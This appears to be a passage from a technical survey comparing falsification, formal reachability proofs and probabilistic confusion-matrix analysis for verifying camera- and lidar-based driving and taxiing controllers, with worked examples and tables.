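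Requirements have also become richer. In *ScenicRules* (2026), Chang, Beyazit and colleagues combine Scenic with 19 driving rules ranked by priority. Each broken rule adds 2^m to a run's error score, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. A collision therefore adds more to the score than breaking all the less important rules together, and there is no need to weigh violations measured in metres against violations measured in metres per second. The researchers also used a language model to help reconstruct near-accidents from real collision reports. Their tests exposed failures in existing driving programs.

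Other work tries to make the simulated images more realistic. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recordings of real drives into simulations in which a camera-based driving network can control the car. It draws the images with Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. *AETHER* (2026) does something similar for cameras and lidar, and adds traffic and pedestrians that react to the car. It also includes a procedure for separating real driving failures from faults of the simulation. *AETHER* found that when tests only replay recorded traffic, the driving system is often blamed for collisions it did not cause. For example, a recorded car behind the tested car would not slow down when the tested car brakes. Engineers therefore have to check that a counterexample is a real driving failure before they repair anything.

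### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to falsification is that an unsuccessful search proves nothing. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) provides a clear example, although none of its test systems uses a camera. It tests a tool in which a language model chooses each simulation after reading the results of earlier ones. The tool came first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six of them it found a violation in the first simulation every time. On four others it found nothing in ten runs of up to 100 simulations. FReaK, an older program, found a violation of all four in every run, after an average of between 2 and 45 simulations. An engineer who had only the language-model tool might have wrongly concluded that the systems met those four requirements.

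Evenly spread samples help only while the number of features is small. With three features, 1,000 points are about as dense as a grid with ten points along each side of a cube, so they can miss a cluster of errors much narrower than a tenth of a side. With six features, the same density requires a million points. No number of points will reveal a failure caused by something the engineers did not vary, such as a wet road in a simulator that draws only dry ones.

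Finding a failure also doesn't show how likely it is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three different tasks. A search aimed at failures will find them more often than a driver would meet them. The share of runs that fail is informative only if engineers sample at random from realistic conditions. With such sampling, 1,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of runs fail, which is a weak guarantee for a braking system that millions of people use.

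Dreossi and colleagues accept that their method cannot prove a complex system correct, but they argue that the same decomposition could support a proof if engineers replaced sampling with exhaustive methods. The engineers would first have to prove which starting conditions are safe with a perfect classifier and which are safe with one that is always wrong. In the example with radar, this is easy for a car that starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Even if the network misses the obstacle in every image, the car brakes at 30 m and stops 5 m short of it. Earlier detection only makes the car stop sooner, so these starting conditions are safe with any network. For a more complicated controller, engineers would also have to prove that a mixture of right and wrong labels is never worse than constant errors.

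That would leave the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on the labels the real network gives. Engineers would have to divide this region into smaller and smaller parts and prove each one safe for every image the camera could produce in it.

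## The case for proving safety against every image a camera model can produce

A proof about a neural network can cover far more images at once than any search could try. In the running example, the car takes an image every 2 m, so it takes at least one between 30 and 32 m from the obstacle. If engineers prove that the network reports the obstacle in every image the camera could take in that range, the car will start to brake at least 30 m from the obstacle and stop at least 5 m from it. The argument doesn't depend on an error rate or on what the network does at other distances.

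To prove something about every image a camera could take, engineers need a description of those images. They use a camera model, a program that turns a state, such as a distance, into the images the camera might produce in that state. The guarantee covers only the images the model can produce.

The latch keeps this example simple. Many controllers instead adjust the braking force after each image, so engineers have to analyze the car's motion through the whole stop.

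### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states, such as every distance from 50 to 50.6 m combined with every speed from 19.8 to 20.1 m/s. For each time step, a program does the following:

1. It bounds the images that the camera model can produce from the current set.
2. It bounds the braking commands that the network can give for those images.
3. It applies the equations of motion to bound the next distance and speed.

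It repeats these steps until the car has stopped in every case or the set touches the obstacle. If the set never touches the obstacle, no run that starts in the original set can end in a collision.

The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the program computes a simpler, larger one. This over-approximation tends to grow with each step and can leave a safe cell unresolved.

For example, suppose a controller always brakes at 0.4 times the current speed, which is 8 m/s² at 20 m/s. With ten decisions a second, each step multiplies the speed by 0.96, so any range of speeds gets 4% narrower. For speeds of 18 to 20 m/s, a crude analysis first calculates the range of braking, 7.2 to 8 m/s², and then combines any speed in the first range with any braking in the second. This includes a car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at only 7.2 m/s², which cannot happen with this controller. The computed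 range of speeds therefore gets 4% wider with each step.

| Time | True range of speeds | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.0 to 20.0 m/s | 18.0 to 20.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 12.0 to 13.3 m/s | 11.2 to 14.1 m/s |
| 2 s | 8.0 to 8.8 m/s | 6.2 to 10.6 m/s |
| 4 s | 3.5 to 3.9 m/s | −1.1 to 8.5 m/s |

According to the analysis, the car could be either stopped or still travelling at 8.5 m/s after 4 seconds. Much of the research on these proofs aims to keep this error small.

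### Proofs for a controller that receives the exact state

In 2019, Tran and colleagues solved this problem for the learned braking controller described earlier, which receives the exact distance and speed. A second small network turns the controller's braking force and the speed into an acceleration. Two older methods combined every possible force with every possible speed, and after only two time steps their sets were too large to be useful.

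Tran and colleagues used star sets instead. A star set describes each state as x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where c is a central point, the v's are fixed directions and the α's are numbers that must satisfy linear inequalities. The method describes the commands with the same α's as the states, so it keeps track of which command belongs to which state.

Each unit in the controller sums its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. If the sum is positive for some states in a star and negative for others, the exact method splits the star in two, so the number of stars can grow with each step. The exact analysis took 831 seconds for 50 steps. A faster version, which puts a single box around all the stars after each step, took 104 seconds, and its error was close to zero for the first 45 steps.

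The researchers then looked for the highest starting speed they could prove safe over 50 steps (3.3 seconds) from each range of distances. The last column below uses the shortest distance in each range and their estimate that full braking stops the simulated car in v²/25 metres.

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Highest speed at which full braking is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
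| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 42 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The proved speeds are far below what the brakes could handle. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the controller only on starts at 25 to 28 m/s from about 100 m away, so it may brake too gently when it starts closer. The method may also have failed to prove some speeds safe that actually are. In a similar test of adaptive cruise control, the method could not prove three of four networks safe for the shortest starting gaps, although random simulations found no failure at those gaps.

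### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) extended such proofs to a network that receives images. Their system steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. The network uses a picture from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (p, in metres) and its heading error (θ, in degrees). The system then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

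The camera model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator draws images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator receives p and θ as inputs, so it learns to draw the runway as the camera would see it in that state. It also receives two extra numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall.

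Katz and colleagues then connected the generator's output to the input of the perception network. The perception network alone has 128 inputs, one for each pixel of an 8-by-16 image, but the combined network has only four: p, θ and the two latent variables. Engineers can easily specify a range for each of these four, whereas they could not specify the set of "all images that look like a runway".

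They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verification program found the smallest and largest steering angles the combined network could produce, and the researchers used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. They marked every cell that lay off the runway, then repeatedly marked every cell from which the aircraft could enter a marked one, until there were none left to mark. Under the model, an aircraft that starts in any of the remaining cells never leaves the runway. These cells cover the full width of the runway as long as the initial heading error is fairly small. A second analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

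Several simplifications made this possible. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a single 200 m stretch of runway, then replaced it with a simpler network that imitates it. They also limited the latent variables to 80% of their original range because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. The narrower range makes the images more realistic, but it also means the proof covers fewer images.

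### Images with a range in every pixel

A camera model can also use the geometry of a scene instead of a trained generator. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues) studied a simulated drone in a scene built from coloured triangles, as in a computer game. A digital camera records exactly the same image from every point in a small enough region, so the network must give the same output throughout that region. The analysis can therefore move the whole region forward in one step without examining the network's weights. This worked in scenes of around 100 triangles, but more complex scenes have too many regions to compute.

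In later work, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues replaced identical images with interval images. An interval image stores a lowest and highest red, green and blue value for each pixel, and these ranges cover everything the camera could record from a region. If a pixel's red value varies from 120 to 200 across the region, the interval image stores those two values. Existing programs can then bound the network's output for all images within these ranges.

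The ranges also allow images that no camera in the scene could take, because they treat each pixel as independent. If two views differ in 100 pixels, the interval image contains every mixture of the two, which is at least 2¹⁰⁰ images. The analysis may therefore find a collision that could not happen. To check, the program works backwards from the triangle that the drone appears to hit and finds the part of the starting region that could lead there. It computes a new interval image for this smaller part, usually with narrower ranges. If the network might still choose several directions, the program divides the part again. It dismisses the collision if no piece follows the path to the triangle.

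With this method, Habeeb and colleagues proved safety and found collisions in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. Their camera model has no training error because it follows the same rules as the software that draws the scene. But each proof covers only one scene, with fixed objects and colours. The vehicle is also simpler than a braking car. Its camera always points the same way, and the network chooses a direction of travel rather than a braking force.

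### Several steps in one

Cai, Fan and Bak returned to generators in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, which introduced the braking benchmark described earlier. The benchmark has 10,000 cells, covering starting distances up to 60 m and starting speeds up to 30 m/s. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40u m/s², where u is the braking command, between 0 and 1.

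They identified two sources of over-approximation in the method of Katz and colleagues. One is the mismatch between states and commands shown in the table of speeds above. To reduce it, they added the equations of motion to the combined network as a final layer, so that a verification program can bound the next state without separating the command from the state that produced it.

The other source is rounding. After each step, the method replaces the computed set with all the cells it touches, and the next step starts from all of those cells. In the braking benchmark, a car in the farthest and slowest cell is at least 59.4 m from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 m/s, so it stops within about 3 cm. But if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it enters the next one. The analysis then has to include cars at the near edge of that cell, still moving at up to 0.3 m/s, and this repeats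 until the computed set reaches the obstacle. Analysing one step at a time, Cai, Fan and Bak could not prove a single cell safe.

They therefore joined several copies of the combined network end to end, so that one calculation covers two or three steps and rounding happens less often. They call this unrolling. They also tried the method on cars that make fewer decisions per second and so travel farther in each step.

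| Decisions per second | Proved safe, 1 step at a time | 2 steps | 3 steps | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| 5 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |

A car that decides less often brakes slightly less well, so simulations found more unsafe cells. Even so, the researchers proved more than twice as many cells safe at 5 decisions a second as at 20. This suggests that most of the cells left unresolved at 20 decisions a second were unresolved because of the method, not the car. But a proof for the slower controller does not apply to the faster one. Unrolling more steps would help, but the combined network becomes so large that Cai, Fan and Bak stopped at three.

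### From 3,868 unresolved cells to none

Some of those cells can be proved safe without analysing the network. The modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s² even without braking, so from a speed of v m/s it stops within about v²/5.06 metres (about 45 m at 15 m/s), whatever the network outputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used this fact to prove 1,105 of the 3,868 cells safe, each in microseconds. CLIPPER, a new verification program that does analyse the network, raised the total only to 1,116.

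CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines. For example, if a ReLU unit's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output lies below the line 0.75(x + 1) and above the line αx, for any α between 0 and 1. Straight lines are easy to pass from layer to layer, and the program can adjust α to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem in two, for example into lower and higher speeds at some time step, and encloses each half separately. It treats nonlinear equations of motion the same way. On 12 test problems without cameras from a 2025 competition, it produced a result for 10, while the next best program produced eight. The braking benchmark has a much larger network but simple motion, so CLIPPER's handling of nonlinear motion helps less there.

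Akinwande and colleagues, the same three researchers, then combined several methods and resolved every cell. They apply the methods in this order:

1. **Falsification:** simulate 5,000 runs from random points in the cell, with random latent variables, and look for a collision.
2. **Forward analysis:** compute the set of reachable states step by step, as described above.
3. **Refinement:** adjust the straight-line bounds and divide the cell into as many as 36 parts (144 for three difficult cells).
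4. **Symbolic analysis:** unroll several steps into one calculation, as Cai, Fan and Bak did.
5. **Backward analysis:** start from the collision states and bound the set of earlier states that could lead to them. If the forward set at some moment lies entirely outside this set, the car is safe.

The next table shows how many cells each method decided at 20 decisions a second. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia H100.

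| | Greyscale images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Nearly all the computing time for the greyscale version went on the cells Cai, Fan and Bak had left unresolved. The 2,669 cells they had already verified took less than 10 GPU-hours. The researchers have analysed almost none of the unresolved colour cells, and they estimate that the full colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

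The two versions also differ in how much variety the proofs cover. Cai, Fan and Bak trained the greyscale generator with four latent variables drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the benchmark, each variable must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Four random draws would all fall in that range about four times in a billion, so the images covered at any one distance are probably almost identical.

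For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a camera model on images from CARLA. Its only latent variable is a physical quantity, the height of the sun. The distance and speed determine the shapes in the picture, and the sun's height z changes only the picture's appearance, by turning each value h in a late layer into (1 + γ(z))h + β(z), where γ and β are learned. A verified cell therefore means that the car stops in time with the sun anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead. The proof holds even if the sun jumps between these positions from one image to the next.

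### How many cells depend on the network

Even full braking, at 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s², cannot prevent a collision from nearly a third of the starting states. In these states, the stopping distance, v²/(2 × 7.93), is greater than the distance to the obstacle. Their area is the integral of v²/15.86 from 0 to 30, or about 568, out of a total of 60 × 30 = 1,800. This share is 31.5%, and it rises to 32% with the benchmark's step-by-step motion.

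The researchers falsified slightly more, 35% of the cells, partly because one failing start is enough to falsify a cell. About 3,310 cells contain at least one start from which full braking fails to prevent a collision. A better network or controller could therefore have prevented every collision in only about 150 of the 3,464 falsified greyscale cells.

The same calculation with a deceleration of 2.53 m/s² gives about 3,775 cells from which the car always stops without any braking command. Backward analysis verified almost exactly this many cells in the greyscale version, so they are probably the same cells, which would be safe even if the network never detected anything.

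The outcome depends on the networks in the remaining cells, about 2,900 of them. They correspond to the region of uncertainty of Dreossi and colleagues. The results look different if only these cells count:

| | Greyscale images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | about 2,760 | about 900 |
| Falsified | about 150 | about 190 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

If the researchers have already verified all the cells where the car needs no braking, they have resolved 82% of the whole colour benchmark but less than 40% of the part where perception matters. The greyscale result is much stronger. In about 95% of the cells that depend on the networks, it proves that the car stops in time for every starting state and every image in the model.

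### Larger networks and more variables

The colour result uses a convolutional perception network, which processes an image in small overlapping patches. The original colour benchmark uses a network with attention, which lets every part of the image affect how the network processes every other part. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, and the products are hard to bound tightly. Akinwande and colleagues compared three perception networks using the colour camera model, giving each 10 GPU-hours. Each run began with the same 100 cells and went on to others if it finished those.

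| Perception network | Weights | Cells verified | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify. An engineer who chose a network for ease of verification would have to accept more than twice the average error. But attention does not rule out a proof. At 10 decisions a second, Cai, Fan and Bak verified 5,707 cells of the original colour benchmark and left 776 unresolved. This took about 3,600 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as long as the convolutional version. At 20 decisions a second, the original colour generator and network together did not fit in the memory of the H100 that Akinwande and colleagues used.

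The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. The benchmark's state includes only distance and speed because the obstacle never moves. If the obstacle could move at 100 different speeds, there would be a million cells instead of 10,000. At the greyscale version's average GPU time per cell, checking them all would take more than 100,000 GPU-hours.

The proofs also have a technical gap. The programs compute their bounds with 32-bit numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim to account for every rounding error. They repeat the final comparisons at higher precision, which makes a wrong verdict less likely but does not rule one out.

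A more serious difficulty is that adding realism to the camera model can make a proof impossible. In the colour version, only the height of the sun varies. If engineers added rain, dirt on the lens and unusual vehicles, the model might contain, for every distance, at least one image in which the network misses the obstacle. Conditions in the model can change freely between images, so the analysis would have to allow for a run made up entirely of such images. The proof would then fail in every cell where the car needs to brake, however unlikely that run might be.

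## The case for computing collision probability from misclassification rates

Every perception network makes errors, and over enough driving any network will miss an obstacle several times in a row. Researchers who favour a probabilistic approach measure how often the network errs on test images and compute how often such errors would end in a collision, rather than trying to prove that repeated misses never happen. If the network could miss the obstacle in every image of a run, a proof that the system always avoids collisions would fail, but the probabilistic calculation weights that run by its probability.

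The approach also needs no model of how the camera forms an image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied Boeing's experimental taxiing system, whose network has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They sorted the aircraft's heading into three classes and replaced both the camera and the network with a table of nine probabilities. When the true class is 0, the network outputs class 0 in 67.5% of test images, class 1 in 30.4% and class 2 in 2.1%. A second table covers the aircraft's sideways position.

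The size of a table of misclassification rates depends on the number of labels, so the large images and complex networks that make proofs difficult do not complicate this method. To fill in the table, engineers only have to run the network on labelled images, which most developers do anyway.

Computing the probability also lets engineers study very rare events. If a collision happens once in a billion approaches, they would need to simulate billions of approaches to estimate its frequency. They can instead calculate it from error rates measured on a few thousand images, if the calculation's assumptions about those errors hold.

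### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues published the basic construction in 2021. It produces a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. Each state gives the car's position and speed. The true situation x, such as a pedestrian at the roadside, stays the same throughout a run, so each situation has its own chain. An algorithm builds the chain as follows:

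1. Take a state s of the car and a label y that the network might output.
2. Use the controller and the equations of motion to find the next state, s′.
3. Look up the entry C(y, x) in the confusion matrix, which is the probability that the network outputs y when the truth is x. Add it to the probability of moving from s to s′.
4. Repeat for every label and every state.

P(s, s′) is the sum of C(y, x) over all labels y that take the car from s to s′. The sum is needed because two labels may lead to the same action. Each column of the matrix sums to 1, so the probabilities of leaving a state also sum to 1.

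Suppose the car in the running example has no latch and its network misses 10% of images. If the car is at 50 m and travelling at 20 m/s, it brakes for the next tenth of a second with probability 0.9, reaching 48.04 m and slowing to 19.2 m/s. With probability 0.1 it doesn't brake, and reaches 48 m still travelling at 20 m/s.

The second half of the method computes the probability V(s) that a run starting in state s meets the requirement. V is 0 in any state that breaks the requirement and 1 in any state where the car has stopped safely. Everywhere else it is an average over the possible next states:

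V(s) = sum of P(s, s′) × V(s′) over all s′

With latched braking, the image at 30 m is the last to arrive in time, so V is 0.9 there. At 32 m the car has two chances, and V is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. At 34 m it is 0.999. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as Storm and PRISM, do this calculation for any requirement in linear temporal logic, and they have handled chains with billions of states.

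Badithela and colleagues proved that the probability computed on the chain equals the probability that the system meets its requirement. In the proof, they treat only the labels as random. They also multiply the probabilities of successive labels, which amounts to assuming that errors in successive images are independent.

### A car approaching a pedestrian

Their example is a road of 65 cells with a pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 for a pedestrian and make no other stops. In each time step the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed, which can then rise or fall by one unit, up to a maximum of 10. The controller acts on the latest label as if it were true. "Pedestrian" makes it prepare to stop at cell 56, "other object" makes it slow to a speed of 1, and "nothing" makes it speed up. The confusion matrix is illustrative:

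| Label | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Consider a car that starts in cell 1 at a speed of 10, with a pedestrian on the pavement. If it slows by one unit in every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly in cell 56. It has no distance to spare, so a single "nothing" label makes the stop impossible. In the first nine steps, "other object" does no harm because it also makes the car slow down. The probability of slowing is therefore 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15 in each of these steps. In the tenth step the car has to come to a complete stop, and only the label "pedestrian" makes it do so. The probability of success is:

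(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

The paper prints this result as 0.895, which is ten times too high. The car stops correctly in about 9% of runs, not 90%.

A car limited to a speed of 1 does much better. It can stop within one step, so only the label just before cell 56 matters, and it stops correctly with a probability of 10/15, or 67%. In general, the probability falls as the starting speed rises. A fast car covers more road between images, so it gets fewer labels before the pavement. It also needs several steps to slow down, so it has less chance to make up for an error. The one small exception is that, with a maximum speed of 10, a car that starts at 10 does slightly better than one that starts at 9, because almost every "other object" label happens to make it act correctly.

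Speed has the opposite effect on the requirement not to stop needlessly. If the object on the pavement is not a pedestrian, a car with a maximum speed of 1 passes without stopping in 13/15 (87%) of runs. Faster cars pass more often because the network must mislabel the object several times before they stop. No single figure for the network's quality could show both effects, and the researchers found that neither maximizing precision nor maximizing recall meets all the requirements.

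### The running example with independent misses

Under latched braking, the car in the running example breaks the 5 m limit only after eleven misses in a row. If misses are independent and each has probability m, the probability of this is m¹¹. At a miss rate of 10%, that is 10⁻¹¹, or once in 100 billion approaches. Hitting the obstacle requires thirteen misses in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻¹³ at the same miss rate.

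These tiny numbers depend on the car having many images to work with:

| Situation | Images in time | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, obstacle visible from 50 m | 11 | 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 m/s, obstacle visible from 50 m | 3 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| 20 m/s, obstacle visible from 30 m | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With the same network, the probability of breaking the limit ranges from one in 100 billion to one in ten. An engineer can therefore tell little about safety from a per-image error rate without combining it with speed, visibility and braking distance.

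The controller matters as well. Suppose the car has no latch and brakes only during the tenth of a second after each detection. If the network detects the obstacle in a share p of images, the average deceleration is 8p m/s² and the stopping distance is roughly:

20² / (2 × 8p) = 25/p metres

For the average run to stop at least 5 m short of an obstacle 50 m away, 25/p must be at most 45, so p must be at least about 0.56. A network that misses about 44% of images just meets this requirement, but nearly half of its runs go past the 45 m limit.

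The Markov chain gives the probability for individual runs. The car loses 0.8 m/s with each detection, so it needs 25 detections to stop. Missed detections at high speed add the most to its stopping distance.

| Miss rate | Average stopping distance without latch | Probability of breaking the limit, without latch | With latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 m | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20% | 31 m | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
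| 30% | 36 m | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 44% | 45 m | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ |

At a miss rate of 30%, the car stops 14 m from the obstacle on average, but about one run in 25 ends too close. At a miss rate of 10%, the latch makes the car tens of thousands of times safer without any change to the network.

### Error rates that change with distance

All these calculations use the same miss rate for every image, although networks tend to miss distant objects more often than close ones. A single matrix averages over all the distances in the test set, and that mix may be very different from the distances at which the car needs to detect objects.

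Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore measured a separate matrix for each 10 m band of distance. The chain is built as before, except that each state uses the matrix for its distance. They tested YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on front-camera images from the first 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each 20-second scene contributes 40 images, and laser measurements supply the true distances.

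The detector found only 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 m, and in the pedestrian example, a car with a maximum speed of 1 met its requirements with a probability of only about 20%. The researchers had chosen a detector trained on a different set of images, and they wanted to compare ways of measuring errors, not to find a good detector. At low speeds, splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the computed probability of success, probably because a slow car makes its decisive choice close to the crossing, where detection is better than average.

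For a car that has to brake early, a single matrix can err in the other direction. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, contains the figures needed to show this. It tested PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar instead of a camera, on 6,019 laser scans from nuScenes. The counts give the following shares of objects that the detector missed entirely:

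| Distance | Pedestrians missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 34% | 10% |
| 11–20 m | 33% | 13% |
| 21–30 m | 35% | 22% |
| 31–40 m | 33% | 28% |
| 41–50 m | none in the data | 38% |
| All distances | 34% | 23% |

For pedestrians, a single miss rate works as well as separate rates for each distance band, but for other objects, such as cars and barriers, the miss rate almost quadruples from the nearest band to the farthest.

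If the latched car of the running example used this detector and approached a stationary vehicle, applying the overall rate of 23% to each of the eleven images would give a probability of breaking the limit of about 1 in 10 million. But five of the images fall in the farthest band, five in the next and only one in the band from 21 to 30 m. Multiplying the separate rates, 0.384⁵ × 0.283⁵ × 0.216, gives about 3 in a million. The estimate from the single matrix is about thirty times lower because that matrix includes many close objects, which the detector finds easily but too late for the car to stay within the limit.

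The bands only partly solve the problem. Cleaveland and colleagues object that such matrices ignore both changes in the detection rate within each band and the uncertainty from measuring that rate on a limited number of images.

Detection also depends on conditions other than distance. For each environmental condition, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures separate probabilities and builds a Markov chain from them. Engineers can use this to find conditions in which the system is unsafe even if its average safety over all conditions looks acceptable.

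### Which errors to count

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every object separately. If three pedestrians stand at a crossing and the network detects two, the matrix records a miss, even though the car still stops. Badithela and colleagues also built matrices from statements that matter to the controller, such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band". Each image then counts once per band, however many pedestrians are in it. Within 10 m, YOLOv3 detected 20% of individual pedestrians, but when counted by band, it detected pedestrians in 27% of the cases where they were the only objects present.

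Counting by distance band can hide dangerous errors. A lidar covers every direction, so a detector might find a pedestrian behind the car and miss the one in front, and the statement "there is a pedestrian within 10 m" would still count as correct. The thesis chapter corrects for this by dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car and checking the statement in each patch. For PointPillars within 10 m, the detection rate was 64% for individual pedestrians, 72% for whole bands and 65% for patches. The band rate was highest mainly because that test was too easy.

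Even with better counting, the computed probabilities of success were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the chapter gives as typical for safety-critical systems. One reason is that the analysis leaves out tracking, in which software remembers an object after detecting it once, so a later miss matters less. A better network would also raise the probability of success. When Badithela and colleagues generated random matrices with different detection rates, the probability came close to 1 once the network detected more than 99% of pedestrians.

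### From a safety target to a detection rate

The calculation can also run backwards, from a target for the whole car to a requirement on the network. This matters because one company often supplies the detector and another the rest of the car. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* works through an example in which the crossing is d units away, with d between 1 and 10. The car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), which is a looser target for more distant crossings.

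The first step is to find out how the car's performance depends on the detection rate r. The researchers tried many rates, computed the probability of success for each with various combinations of the remaining errors, and fitted a straight line below all the results. For pedestrians, the probability of success is at least 1.58r − 0.622 whenever r is at least 0.6. Setting this equal to the target and solving for r gives:

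r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

At d = 1, the network has to detect about 96% of pedestrians for the car to succeed in 89% of runs. At d = 5, detecting about 71% is enough to meet the much weaker target of success in 50% of runs. A supplier can test a detector against these detection rates without knowing how the controller works.

The straight line makes the requirement simple but somewhat less accurate. Even with perfect detection, r = 1, it guarantees success in only 95.8% of runs. Engineers could not use it to derive a requirement for a target of 99.9%, let alone 1 − 10⁻⁶. They would have to fit a closer bound to the rates near 1.

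### Designing a controller around the errors

If engineers know how a network errs, they can also design the controller to allow for those errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this, called DeepDECS. In its first example, a small robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. A network predicts whether the two are about to collide, and the robot either goes on or waits 5 seconds and checks again. Each journey must have at least a 0.9 probability of being collision-free and should take as little time as possible.

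DeepDECS also uses quick checks of how far to trust each prediction. One check passes if the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 80%. Another passes if the network is locally robust at that input. The researchers measure a separate confusion matrix for each result of the checks. With the confidence check alone, their 49,000 test cases divide as follows:

| Prediction | Check | When a collision is coming | When none is coming |
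|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | passed | 41% | 3% |
| Collision | failed | 50% | 19% |
| No collision | passed | 3% | 58% |
| No collision | failed | 6% | 20% |

When no collision is coming and the check fails, the network is right only about half the time. A "no collision" prediction that passes the check is much more reliable, and the controller can use this difference.

In the researchers' model, the other machine is nearby with probability 0.8 and, if nearby, is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A robot that never waits would therefore collide on 20% of journeys. If it waits whenever the network predicts a collision, the figures in the table give a collision rate of 2.8% and an average wait of 2.3 seconds. If it also waits after a "no collision" prediction that fails the check, the collision rate falls to 1.2% and the average wait rises to 4.0 seconds. Both rules meet the requirement.

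DeepDECS searches for such rules automatically. It gives the robot a separate probability of waiting for each row of the table and tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 14,641 combinations. PRISM computes the collision probability and average journey time for each. The method discards combinations that break the requirement and keeps those for which no other combination is both safer and faster. An engineer then chooses among them.

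Calinescu and colleagues proved that adding another check never makes the best available controllers worse, because a controller can ignore a useless check. In their experiments, one check helped a great deal and a second added little. They also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. These controllers' actual performance differed considerably from the predictions, so engineers could not have relied on the predictions to choose a safe one.

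Their second example is closer to everyday driving. A car that partly drives itself uses a network to judge whether the driver is attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses which combination of light, sound and vibration to alert the driver with. More alerts reduce the risk but annoy the driver. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far. It ran for five hours on five processors. The controllers that used the confidence check came much closer to the performance possible with a perfect network than those without it.

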